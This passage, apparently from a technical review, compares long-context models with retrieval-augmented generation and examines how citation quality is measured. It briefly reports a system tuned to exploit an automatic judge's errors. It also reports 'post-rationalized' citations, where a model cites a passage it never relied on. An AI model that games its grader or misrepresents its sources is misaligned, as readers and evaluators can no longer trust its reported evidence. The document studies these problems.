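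On the full set, long context answered 56.3% of the questions correctly and retrieval with RAPTOR 49.0%. That gap of about 7 points is less than half the 18 points between the best and worst retrieval methods. If Li, Cao and colleagues had tested only keyword search, they would probably have reported a much larger lead for long context. Still, retrieval correctly answered 1,294 questions that long context got wrong, nearly a tenth of the total.

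The result also depended on where the text came from. The table shows five of the 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Long context | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 79% | 65% |
| QuALITY | Stories | 84% | 75% |
| NovelQA | Novels | 54% | 47% |
| QASPER | Research papers | 33% | 32% |
| MultiDoc2Dial | Dialogue | 9% | 24% |

Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that retrieval works better on papers and conversations because these already come in natural pieces, such as sections and turns. They also warn that the Wikipedia datasets may be unfair to retrieval. The dataset creators built each long text by gathering relevant passages and adding unrelated ones, so part of the retrieval work was already done. Chunking then cuts those passages up again.

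The dialogue result also depends on the scoring rule. By exact match, only retrieval was right on 29 questions, and only long context was right on 5. When the researchers also counted which answer shared more words with the reference answer, long context scored higher on 65 questions and retrieval on 58.

In artificial tests, rewording the question can change which method scores higher. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* includes a test in which a sentence such as "the passkey is 123456" is hidden in irrelevant text. When asked for the passkey, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 80.3% of the time with retrieval and 65.3% with the whole text. When asked for the "special token" hidden in the text, it was right 4.6% of the time with retrieval and 69.3% with the whole text.

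### How much text the search passes on

The same study's headline result comes from retrieving five chunks. On the seven datasets with shorter texts, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 45.5 with the whole document. With retrieval it averaged 20.2 from one chunk, 37.9 from five, 41.2 from ten and 44.1 from fifty. Long context's lead therefore ranged from about 25 points to about 1.5, depending on how many chunks the researchers chose to retrieve. However, fifty chunks contained 95% as many tokens as the whole document, so retrieval could leave out little of the text at that setting.

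*In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (Yu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2024) found that answer quality rises and then falls as more chunks are added. On multiple-choice questions about very long texts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.7% with 16,000 tokens of chunks, 88.7% with 24,000 and 85.6% with 48,000. On open questions about such texts, the 70B model peaked at 48,000 tokens and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 16,000. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) reports the same rise and fall and attributes it to distractors, since each further chunk is less likely to contain evidence but may still look relevant.

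Stronger models can use more retrieved passages before their performance peaks. *U-NIAH* (2025) cites studies in which commercial models such as GPT-4 kept improving as the search returned more passages, for example up to 64, while open-weight models got worse past a certain point. A comparison that gives every model the same number of passages may therefore test one model at its best and another well past its peak.

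Passage length also matters. In *LongRAG* (2024), retrieving 200 short passages within 40,000 tokens raised the search's recall to 91%, but the answers got much worse because so many of the passages were distractors. When the researchers retrieved long passages instead, the answers improved or held steady as they added more, up to eight.

### The order of the chunks

Most retrieval systems give the model chunks in order of search score, so a passage from the end of a novel can come before one from the beginning. Yu and colleagues at Nvidia put the chunks back in document order. They tested this on two datasets from ∞Bench, a benchmark of very long texts.

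| Input | Open questions (F1, out of 100) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks in order of score | 38.4 | 81.2% |
| Whole text, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.1 | 85.6% |
| Chunks in document order | 44.4 | 88.7% |

Retrieval loses to long context on both datasets when the chunks are ordered by score, but wins on both when they are in document order.

The comparison involves two different models, though, because the retrieval scores come from Llama 3.1 70B. Yu and colleagues also ran Llama and GPT-4o without retrieval, but their windows were too small for many of the books, so these models read only 117,000 tokens on average, compared with 188,000 to 196,000 for Gemini. The study shows that order can determine which approach scores higher, but it leaves open which is better when the same model is used for both and can read the whole book.

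*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) separated the effect of order from the effect of length by giving each method the same token budget. GPT-4o answered the same 229 multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench. Simple retrieval cut each text into chunks of at most 100 tokens and searched once. RAPTOR used the same embedding model but added its tree of summaries.

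| Token budget | Chunks in order of score | Chunks in document order | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 20,000 | 86.9% | 91.4% | 84.4% |
| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

Putting the retrieved chunks in document order made no real difference at 1,500 tokens but added about 5 points (12 questions) at 30,000. A few chunks make sense in almost any order, but hundreds are hard to follow when shuffled. The researchers also tested ReadAgent, a system in which the model divides the text into pages, summarizes each one and decides which to reread. It scored 90.3% using 86,000 tokens per question, while simple retrieval in document order did about as well with 10,000.

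These texts averaged 184,000 tokens, too long for GPT-4o's window, so there was no whole-text score to compare. On QuALITY, whose texts average about 5,800 tokens, GPT-4o got 91.2% right with the whole text and 90.4% with up to 8,000 tokens of chunks in document order. Most of the texts would fit in full within that limit.

RAPTOR came last at every budget in Laitenberger and colleagues' comparison, but it was the best search method Li, Cao and colleagues tried. Laitenberger and colleagues' result is better evidence about whether RAPTOR's summaries help, because the summaries were the only difference between RAPTOR and the simple retrieval method that ordered passages by score. Li, Cao and colleagues compared complete systems that also cut and embedded the text differently.

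Even two simple retrieval systems can give very different results. On the ∞Bench multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 41.1% in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* with five chunks of 300 words, and 76.2% in Laitenberger and colleagues' test with a similar amount of text. The two teams used different embedding models, chunk lengths, instructions and versions of GPT-4o, and nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed to the gap.

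Order matters less for short factual questions. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models the top five passages in various orders, some of which put the best passages in the positions each model uses best. No order did significantly better than a random one. A good search ranks strong distractors near the top along with the evidence, so moving the top passages to a favored position makes the model more likely to use both. The passages also came from a large collection rather than one long text, so reordering them could not restore a plot or argument.

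### Different documents for each approach

A comparison is also hard to interpret if the two approaches start from different documents. In the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, only the retrieval system had to find the right articles.

Comparisons can also put the long-context model at a disadvantage. When a text is longer than the model's window, researchers usually cut off the end, as Li, Cao and colleagues did, so the model loses evidence that retrieval can still find. Du, Hu and colleagues instead counted novels that exceeded the window as failures for long context. That is reasonable when choosing a system for such texts, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

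### Refusals and the grader

Researchers often have another model grade the answers, and this grading is most error-prone on refusals. The grader used by Hamilton and colleagues marked some justified refusals as wrong. *Eywa* (2026) describes the opposite error in a scoring program for LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. The program could credit a model for refusing a question that the conversation did answer, if the retrieved text did not contain the reference answer word for word.

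Refusals can also make two methods' average scores look similar when their performance differs. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on research papers, long context and retrieval had similar overall scores. Twelve of the 50 questions had no answer in the papers, and the models using retrieval did well on those 12 because they refused often. They also refused 24% to 40% of the questions that had answers, compared with 13% to 18% for long context. LaRA's average also combines questions with and without answers.

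A model can score low for reasons other than poor reading or poor search. In *MuninAI* (2026), three models did worse with a fixed set of retrieved documents than with no documents. Two Qwen models declined to answer questions they could otherwise answer from memory. The third, gpt-oss-20b, ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

Model graders have other weaknesses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) cites work that identified 12 kinds of bias in them. It also cites a check of RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for RAG, which found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings.

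### Questions the model saw in training

Many test questions come from Wikipedia or famous books, which are in models' training data. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* mentions cases where a model gave the reference answer word for word, such as "meticulously", although the word did not appear in the text it had received.

The researchers had models answer 200 MuSiQue questions from memory. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23.6, only 3 points less than with retrieved chunks. They then removed the questions each model could answer without documents. Gemini's lead with long context grew from 13.7 to 16.3 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.5 points disappeared. Answering from memory can therefore hide or create a difference between the approaches.

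Telling Gemini to answer only from the passages lowered its average score with whole documents from 50.6 to 45.5 on the seven datasets, and its MuSiQue score from 54.6 to 40.2. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relied less on memory, though it may also have refused more often.

That instruction can make retrieval look harmful. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model was about six points more accurate with no documents than with retrieved passages. The model could answer from memory that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the search missed that fact, it followed its instructions and replied that it lacked the information. Almost any model could answer this question about a famous quarterback from memory, so the result does not carry over to private documents such as a client's lease.

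### A checklist for new comparisons

- Did both approaches start from the same documents, and did the whole text fit in the window?
- How many tokens did the search pass on? A study that tried only one small amount may have underrated retrieval, especially with a strong model.
- Which search method did the researchers use, and did they keep the chunks in document order? If the evidence comes from one long text, look for a result in that order.
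- How well did the model do with no documents? If it did nearly as well, the test is mostly about memory.
- How did the researchers count refusals? *MOSAIC* (2026) gives the share of unanswerable questions that a system refuses next to the share of answerable ones it refuses, so a system that always refuses cannot look good. *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026) ranks six search strategies with refusals left out and again with refusals scored as zero, and the ranking stays the same.
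- Who graded the answers? *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), which compares a memory system with retrieval, is a good model. Both systems had the same instructions on answer format, the grader came from a different model family and did not know which system wrote which answer, and the researchers repeated the main analysis with a word-overlap score.
- How many questions did only one approach get right? In a test with 50 questions, a lead of 4 points is two answers.

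## How are citations produced and measured?

Readers need citations that link an answer's statements to passages so that they can check the answer against the documents. Accuracy scores do not measure whether readers can do this. The same methods of adding and scoring citations apply whether the model is given whole documents or retrieved passages.

A model can also name sources without being given any documents, but it often makes them up. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% to 91% of the references they gave from memory.

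### Ways to attach a source

In free citation, the model is prompted to write an identifier, such as a passage number, as it generates each statement, but nothing prevents it from writing the number of a passage that does not exist.

Constrained citation prevents made-up identifiers and inexact quotations. A model generates text by choosing each token from a set of candidates, so software can remove the candidates that would lead to either error. Huang and colleagues did this with models they had trained to cite documents from their training data. The models could cite only real titles, but they could still choose the wrong one. A better training method raised citation precision by up to 30 percentage points without changing the list of permitted titles.

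In after-the-fact citation, the system finishes the answer first, and then a search program looks for a passage that matches each statement. This works with any model, but there may be no matching passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested this method with ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. When the model answered from memory, its answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as the 40.4% with five retrieved passages to read. But the citations added afterwards fully supported only 26.7% of its statements, compared with 73.6% when the model read the passages and cited them itself. The answers from memory were often correct without resembling any passage in the search results.

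### What commercial interfaces guarantee

With Anthropic's citation feature, the model doesn't have to write out quotations. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the interface splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences. The model uses a compact format to mark the sentences that support a claim, and software converts each mark into a location and copies the text from there. The location is a character range in a plain text document and a page range in a PDF. In an earlier version of *Citations*, Anthropic guaranteed that these locations would exist in the supplied documents.

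The reader therefore sees real text, but the model chooses the sentences and can choose the wrong ones. For example, it might cite the table on page 41 of the compressor manual for the claim that the intake filter lasts 250 hours in a quarry, when the quoted row gives 500 hours. The feature also does not guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither. The model cannot cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

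OpenAI leaves more of the work to the developer. Its guide to citation formatting recommends giving each block of text a fixed identifier and telling the model to write that identifier between special markers. The developer's software must then find the markers, check that the identifiers exist and display the passages. This is free citation, since the ban on inventing identifiers is only an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI warns that models make more citation errors with unfamiliar formats, especially when they do little reasoning before answering.

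OpenAI also runs a search tool, so developers don't have to build their own. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the tool's answers cite files, but it returns the retrieved passages only if the developer asks for them. In a sample response from OpenAI, each citation has a file name and a position. Steve, an OpenAI engineer, explains in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?* that the position marks where the citation belongs in the answer. Readers can't use it to find the cited passage in the file, which is a problem if the file is a 200-page manual.

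Google Cloud links each claim to numbered chunks and gives each link a confidence score from 0 to 1. Developers can use the scores to decide which citations to check first, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the chunk supports the claim.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually measure support with definitions from Gao, Yen and colleagues, who introduced the ALCE benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused ALCE and finds only one other citation benchmark used more than once.

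ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement. For a statement *s* that cites the set of passages *C*, φ(*C*, *s*) is 1 if those passages together support the whole statement and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one citation and for which φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. A statement with no citation therefore lowers recall even if it is true.

Citation precision is the share of citations that count as correct. A citation *c* counts if its statement has full support and *c* is not superfluous. It is superfluous if

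φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A cited passage does not count if it fails to support the statement alone and the other passages support the statement just as well without it. If two passages each support the whole statement, both count. Gao, Yen and colleagues allowed this because careful writers often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

F1 combines the two measures into one score. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two:

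F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table applies these rules to an answer about the air compressor, with three statements and four citations.

| Statement | Cited passages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard interval for the intake filter is 500 hours. | Table on page 41 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| In dusty air, all service intervals halve. | Note on page 163; instructions for changing the oil filter | Yes | 1 of 2 |
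| In dusty air, the intake filter needs changing every 250 hours. | Table on page 41 | No | 0 of 1 |

The oil filter instructions are superfluous because they do not mention dust, and the note supports the second statement without them. Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 2/3. Two of the four citations count, so precision is 1/2. F1 is 2 × (1/2) × (2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

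The third statement is true, but its citation does not support it, because the table does not mention dust. If the model had also cited the note on page 163, both citations would count, because the two passages support the statement together but not alone. Recall would then be 1, precision 4/5 and F1 about 0.89.

### Deciding whether a passage supports a statement

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a model calculate φ. ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether the second must be true if the first is. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that its decisions matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision.

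The automatic test is least reliable when it marks citations as superfluous. People agreed with only 66.1% of those judgments, mainly because the model cannot detect partial support. Suppose a statement gives both the 500-hour interval and the rule about dust, and cites the table, the note and a third passage that repeats the rule. The third passage supports half of the statement, so a person would accept it, but the test marks it as superfluous because the table and the note already cover everything.

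A system can also exploit a judge's errors. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample that people also checked, this raised automatic recall on ASQA by 8.6 points, from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall by only 4.6 points, from 74.7% to 79.3%. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. If developers have tuned a system on one judge, a different judge should score it.

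Citation scores are also a poor measure of answer quality. When the researchers copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result as the source, citation precision and recall were both 98.7%. These answers contained 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers.

Newer studies often use a general language model as the judge, and their rules can differ from ALCE's. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a citation as precise if the passage contains anything relevant to the statement, and gives half credit for recall when the support is partial. Under these rules, the table on page 41 would be a precise citation for the third statement about the compressor, and the statement would probably get half credit for recall. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the rules match. The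 judge's F1 exactly matched Wang and colleagues' own for 81.0% of the 200 statements they scored by hand as a check.

### How large should a cited passage be?

Many systems ask models to cite single sentences because these are quick to read. Wang and colleagues tested whether this makes citations worse. They gave four open-weight models whole documents divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The text was the same at every chunk size. The models answered 585 questions, producing about 61,000 statements.

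Larger chunks include more text in each citation, which alone could raise scores. To control for this, the researchers compared only statements that cited similar numbers of sentences in total. Chunks of one or two sentences gave the lowest F1. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

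| Sentences cited per statement | F1 with the smallest chunks compared | F1 with the best chunk size |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1) | 0.687 (4) |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1) | 0.667 (8) |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2) | 0.677 (4) |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (4) | 0.688 (32) |

One explanation is that a single sentence, like a chunk separated from its document, may not show who or what it is about. Models also tend to find the right part of a document but miss the exact sentence, and a citation to a larger chunk is more likely to include that sentence.

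Chunk size can change which model scores higher. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 0.536 to 0.398 with two-sentence chunks, but lost to it with four-sentence chunks. The best chunk size also depended on the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 16 sentences for summarizing government reports, where the evidence comes in long continuous passages, and four sentences for HotpotQA's multi-hop questions.

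The table probably exaggerates the effect. A chunk counts as precise if any of its sentences is relevant, which is more likely when it has more sentences. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the precision of GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not benefit from this leniency, and recall was also highest at an intermediate size (eight sentences) for the two largest models. So some of the gain is real, but the study does not show how much.

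The rows also compare different kinds of statement. The third row compares statements that cite exactly one eight-sentence chunk with statements that cite about ten single-sentence chunks. Models may cite that many sentences mainly for complicated statements that are hard to support at any chunk size. A separate test avoids this problem by using all the statements. For each dataset, the researchers chose the best chunk size on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. F1 was on average 23% higher than with single-sentence chunks, and for Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.520 to 0.675. This test still used the lenient precision rule.

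Answer accuracy hardly changed when each model moved from single sentences to its best size for citations, with differences between −2.3% and +4.4%.

Single-sentence citations are not always quick to check. When models cited 8 to 15 separate sentences for one statement, only 30% to 39% were relevant. The researchers did not measure how long readers take to check citations of different sizes. OpenAI recommends blocks as the default unit, saying that line numbers are harder for models and that naming a whole document is imprecise. Anthropic uses single sentences by default, but the model can cite several in a row, and developers can supply larger blocks.

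### Free, constrained and after-the-fact citation compared

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing citations with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. After each claim, the model had to name a document and quote the supporting text word for word. The questions came from ASQA, from the biomedical dataset BioASQ, and from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields.

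In the free version, the prompt asked for this format. In the constrained version, software allowed only tokens that fitted the format and, inside a quotation, only text from the cited document. A third version repaired free citations by replacing slightly wrong quotations with the most similar text in the document the model had named. The researchers also tested adding citations entirely after the fact, using a search program to match finished answers to sentences in the documents.

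The scores below show how closely the quotations matched the reference passages, as an F1 out of 100.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Qwen | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Free, Gemma | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| Constrained, Qwen | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Constrained, Gemma | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Repaired, Qwen | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Repaired, Gemma | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| After the fact | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

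Constraining or repairing the quotations helped in every case except Gemma on BioASQ, where free citation did better. Repair beat constraint for both models on all three datasets, though sometimes only slightly. The highest score on BioASQ, 44.0, came from ReClaim, an earlier constrained method that uses models trained specifically for citation.

After-the-fact citation did best on ASQA, where the search was easy because each question came with an average of 1.6 documents. In the 2023 test by Gao, Yen and colleagues, the search had to choose among 100 passages. When each question came with five biomedical documents, after-the-fact citation did worse than repaired citation.

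Strict formats led to unanswered questions. If the output still broke the rules after three retries, the constrained and repaired systems returned a statement that they could not answer from the documents, which happened about 40% of the time on ASQA. The models also tended to cite the documents that came first. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents.

A quotation can score low in this table and still support its claim, because the document may contain suitable passages other than the reference ones. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave free, constrained and repaired citations high average ratings for support. The models tested had 8 and 12 billion parameters, and leading models would probably misquote less.

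### Support and reliance

A citation may support a statement without showing where the statement came from. A model can answer from parametric knowledge and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization, and counts a citation as faithful only if the passage was in the model's input, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. After-the-fact citation cannot meet the last condition, because the search for a source starts after the answer is complete.

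Citation precision and recall measure only whether the cited passages support the claims. A post-rationalized citation, which the model adds to justify an answer it reached without using the passage, can therefore score as well as a faithful one. Anthropic (2025) introduced its citation feature as a way to see the passages that Claude uses to generate its responses. The feature guarantees that a cited location exists, but not that the passage there supports the claim or that Claude relied on it.

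To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where it gave no information. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

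| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase, about two-thirds of the total. They suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words, but they do not show that 57% of its ordinary citations were post-rationalized, since the researchers planted the phrases to induce such citations. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed, without checking, that the added phrase did not change how the model produced its answer. The test is evidence that the problem exists in one model, but weak evidence of how common it is in newer ones.

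Support is enough for a reader who can open the cited page and judge it. Reliance matters more when the passage is hard to evaluate, as in law or medicine, or when the documents might change. A developer can test for reliance by editing the evidence. If the developer changed the filter interval on page 41 of the compressor manual from 500 hours to 400, a model relying on the manual would answer 200 hours for a quarry, where the interval is halved. A model that still answered 250 and cited page 41 would not be relying on that page.

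## Are citations more precise from whole documents or from retrieved passages?

A model can cite only what is in its input. If the context window contains all 600 numbered chunks of the compressor manual, the model has 600 candidates for every citation. With retrieval, it has ten, which the search has already picked for their resemblance to the question. Retrieval should therefore improve citation precision by making a wrong choice less likely.

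The drawback of retrieval is that the model cannot cite a passage the search missed. If the note on page 163 is not among the ten chunks, the model will probably write that the interval is 500 hours and cite the table on page 41. Citation precision and recall are then both perfect, but the answer is wrong for a quarry. Citation scores don't account for statements the model should have made but didn't, so they mean little without a measure of the answers' accuracy.

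### Longer inputs, worse citations

*L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models from 2024 on eleven tasks, with inputs of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. The benchmark divided each text into numbered segments of 128 or 256 tokens and required the models to put segment numbers after each statement. An entailment model then judged whether the cited segments supported the statements.

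The table shows results for five of the models when they received the whole text. The answer score is the percentage of the reference answer that the response contained.

| Model | One document: answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Several documents: answer | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.0 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 55.6 |
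| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 32.1 | 38.1 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.1 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 76.4 | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 68.8 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2 57B | 61.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 57.5 | 17.3 | 12.1 |

On single-document questions, answer scores differ by no more than about ten points, while citation precision ranges from 5% to 39%. Tang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that open-weight models tend to answer from parametric knowledge rather than the text.

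A second test used the same questions but added irrelevant text. GPT-4o's citation F1 on NarrativeQA fell from 62.1 with inputs of up to 8,000 tokens to 33.3 with 16,000 to 32,000, although its answers did not get worse. The paper calls GPT-4o relatively stable, which is true of its results on the other tasks. When Llama 3.1 70B summarized government reports, its citation F1 fell from 57.6 to 17.6 over the same range, while its summary score fell from 25.4 to 21.6. A longer input can therefore make citations much less accurate with far less effect on the answer. *Ref-Long* (2025), a benchmark of how well models refer to documents in long inputs, also found significant shortcomings across 13 models, including GPT-4o.

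For six of the tasks, Tang, Zhou and colleagues used a search program to select the 32 segments of the same text most similar to the question. Citation quality rose markedly, especially for the open-weight models, and Llama 3.1 70B with retrieval did about as well as GPT-4o or better. Answer quality fell slightly, probably because the search left out some useful context. The 2024 paper shows these scores in charts without giving the numbers. The results may understate the effect for long documents, because 32 segments hold 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which is most or all of the shortest texts.

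The published version of *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds tests of methods that compress long inputs or process them faster. It reports a trade-off there too, between citation quality and either speed or answer quality.

### The same texts, with and without a search step

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports figures for a similar comparison. The researchers wrote a benchmark of 1,000 English and Chinese questions and used GPT-4o as the judge, with lenient rules much like those of Wang and colleagues. They tested GLM-4, a model made by Zhipu AI, where some of them work. It cited either 128-token chunks or sentences, singly or in runs. With retrieval, it received the 40 chunks or 40 sentences that best matched the question.

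| Unit of citation | Input | Citation F1 | Answer correctness | Average tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk | Whole text | 51.6 | 73.2 | 128 |
| Chunk | 40 retrieved chunks | 72.5 | 67.3 | 128 |
| Sentence | Whole text | 65.4 | 73.7 | 169 |
| Sentence | 40 retrieved sentences | 79.1 | 62.2 | 48 |

Retrieving chunks raised citation F1 by 21 points and lowered answer correctness by 6, while retrieving sentences raised citation F1 by 14 points and lowered correctness by 12. Citations from retrieved sentences were much shorter, so citation length does not explain their higher F1.

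The gain was largest on the set with the longest texts, which has 50 real user questions. F1 with chunks rose there from 33.9 to 69.7. The loss of correctness varied even more. Retrieval did not lower correctness on a Chinese set of questions about web search results. On summaries of government reports, correctness fell from 59.4 to 29.0 with retrieved sentences, because forty sentences are too few to summarize a long report.

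Giving a model fewer chunks to cite from can improve its citations even when the answer stays the same. In a further experiment, GLM-4 answered from the whole text, then added citations to the finished answer. It chose them either from all the chunks or from about 40 that a search had matched to the answer's sentences. Citation F1 was 47.3 with all the chunks and 63.8 with the 40. Retrieval might also improve citation scores because a model with less material writes a simpler answer, but this experiment shows that can't be the only cause.

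With sentences as the unit, the gap shrank to 57.3 for the whole text against 62.8 for retrieved sentences. For the government reports, the whole text scored higher, at 82.8 against 67.5. A sentence in a summary often draws on several parts of a report, and a search for similar sentences can easily miss some of them.

### Training a model to cite

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make whole-text citation work without a search step. They had GLM-4 write a question and answer for each of about 50,000 documents. For each sentence of the answer, a search program found similar chunks of the document. GLM-4 attached the chunks that supported the sentence, then narrowed each chunk down to the relevant sentences. The researchers discarded answers in which fewer than a fifth of the statements had citations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B on the remaining 44,600 examples, which had documents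 of up to 128,000 tokens.

The table gives averages across the benchmark's five groups of questions, with the whole text as input.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 | Average tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard version | 29.0 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to cite | 83.4 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 85 |
| GLM-4-9B, standard version | 33.3 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 96 |
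| GLM-4-9B, trained to cite | 82.7 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 220 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.5 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 132 |

The trained 8B model beat GPT-4o by about ten points on precision and by less than four on recall, and its citations were well under half as long. The improvement came from the citations in the training data. A control model trained on the same questions and answers without citations scored 6.3 on the longest texts, while the version of GLM-4-9B trained with citations scored 63.6.

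These results also weaken the conclusion that open-weight models answer from memory. The standard versions often failed to follow the citation format, and sometimes found no evidence or only partly relevant evidence. A model that uses the text but can't write usable citations gets the same low score as one that ignores it.

Scattered evidence was harder to learn from. When the researchers built the training data from individually retrieved sentences, the citations became lists of unconnected numbers, and F1 on the longest texts fell to 50.1.

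The researchers also scored 150 responses by hand. Their scores were higher than GPT-4o's (an F1 of 82.6 for the trained 8B model, compared with 67.4), but they ranked the three models they checked in the same order. GPT-4o tended to reject cited sentences containing words such as "he" or "our method", whose meaning depends on earlier text. The trained models were tested only on whole texts, so it is unclear how much retrieval would still have helped them.

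### Eleven papers or three paragraphs

The comparisons so far involve models from 2024, but Banerjee and colleagues tested newer ones. In their experiment with research papers, both approaches started from the same eleven papers, and the models had to cite numbered paragraphs. Whole papers led to better answers to the questions that the papers could answer, but retrieved passages led to better citations. Evidence F1 in this table measures how well the cited paragraphs match the ones expert annotators marked.

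| Model | All eleven papers | Three retrieved paragraphs | Three paragraphs, with their papers' titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.415 | 0.543 | 0.607 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.433 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.488 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.351 | 0.653 | 0.567 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.507 | 0.653 | 0.610 |

Retrieval scored higher for all five models, but the size of its lead needs careful interpretation because citing well is easy with only three paragraphs to choose from. If only one paragraph is correct and the model cites all three, precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.5.

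Refusals may also have raised retrieval's score, because the models refused more of the twelve unanswerable questions with retrieval than with whole documents. If a refusal without citations counts as a perfect match, each one adds 0.02 to the average over all 50 questions. With the better retrieval version for each model, there were one to five extra refusals, which would add 0.02 to 0.10. For every model, that is less than half of retrieval's lead, so most of the lead must come from something else.

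Requiring a citation to match the annotators' choice is also stricter than requiring it to support the statement. In an early run, about 44% of the citations in the version with abstracts pointed to a title or an abstract. The annotators had not marked abstracts as evidence, so these citations counted as wrong even where the abstract stated the answer. Banerjee and colleagues then banned such citations, and evidence F1 rose by 0.04 to 0.15. A paper may state a finding in its introduction, results and conclusion, so this scoring probably penalizes models given all three. The two 2024 studies measured support directly and still favored retrieval, so the scoring method probably doesn't fully explain retrieval's advantage.

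### Right answers with incomplete evidence

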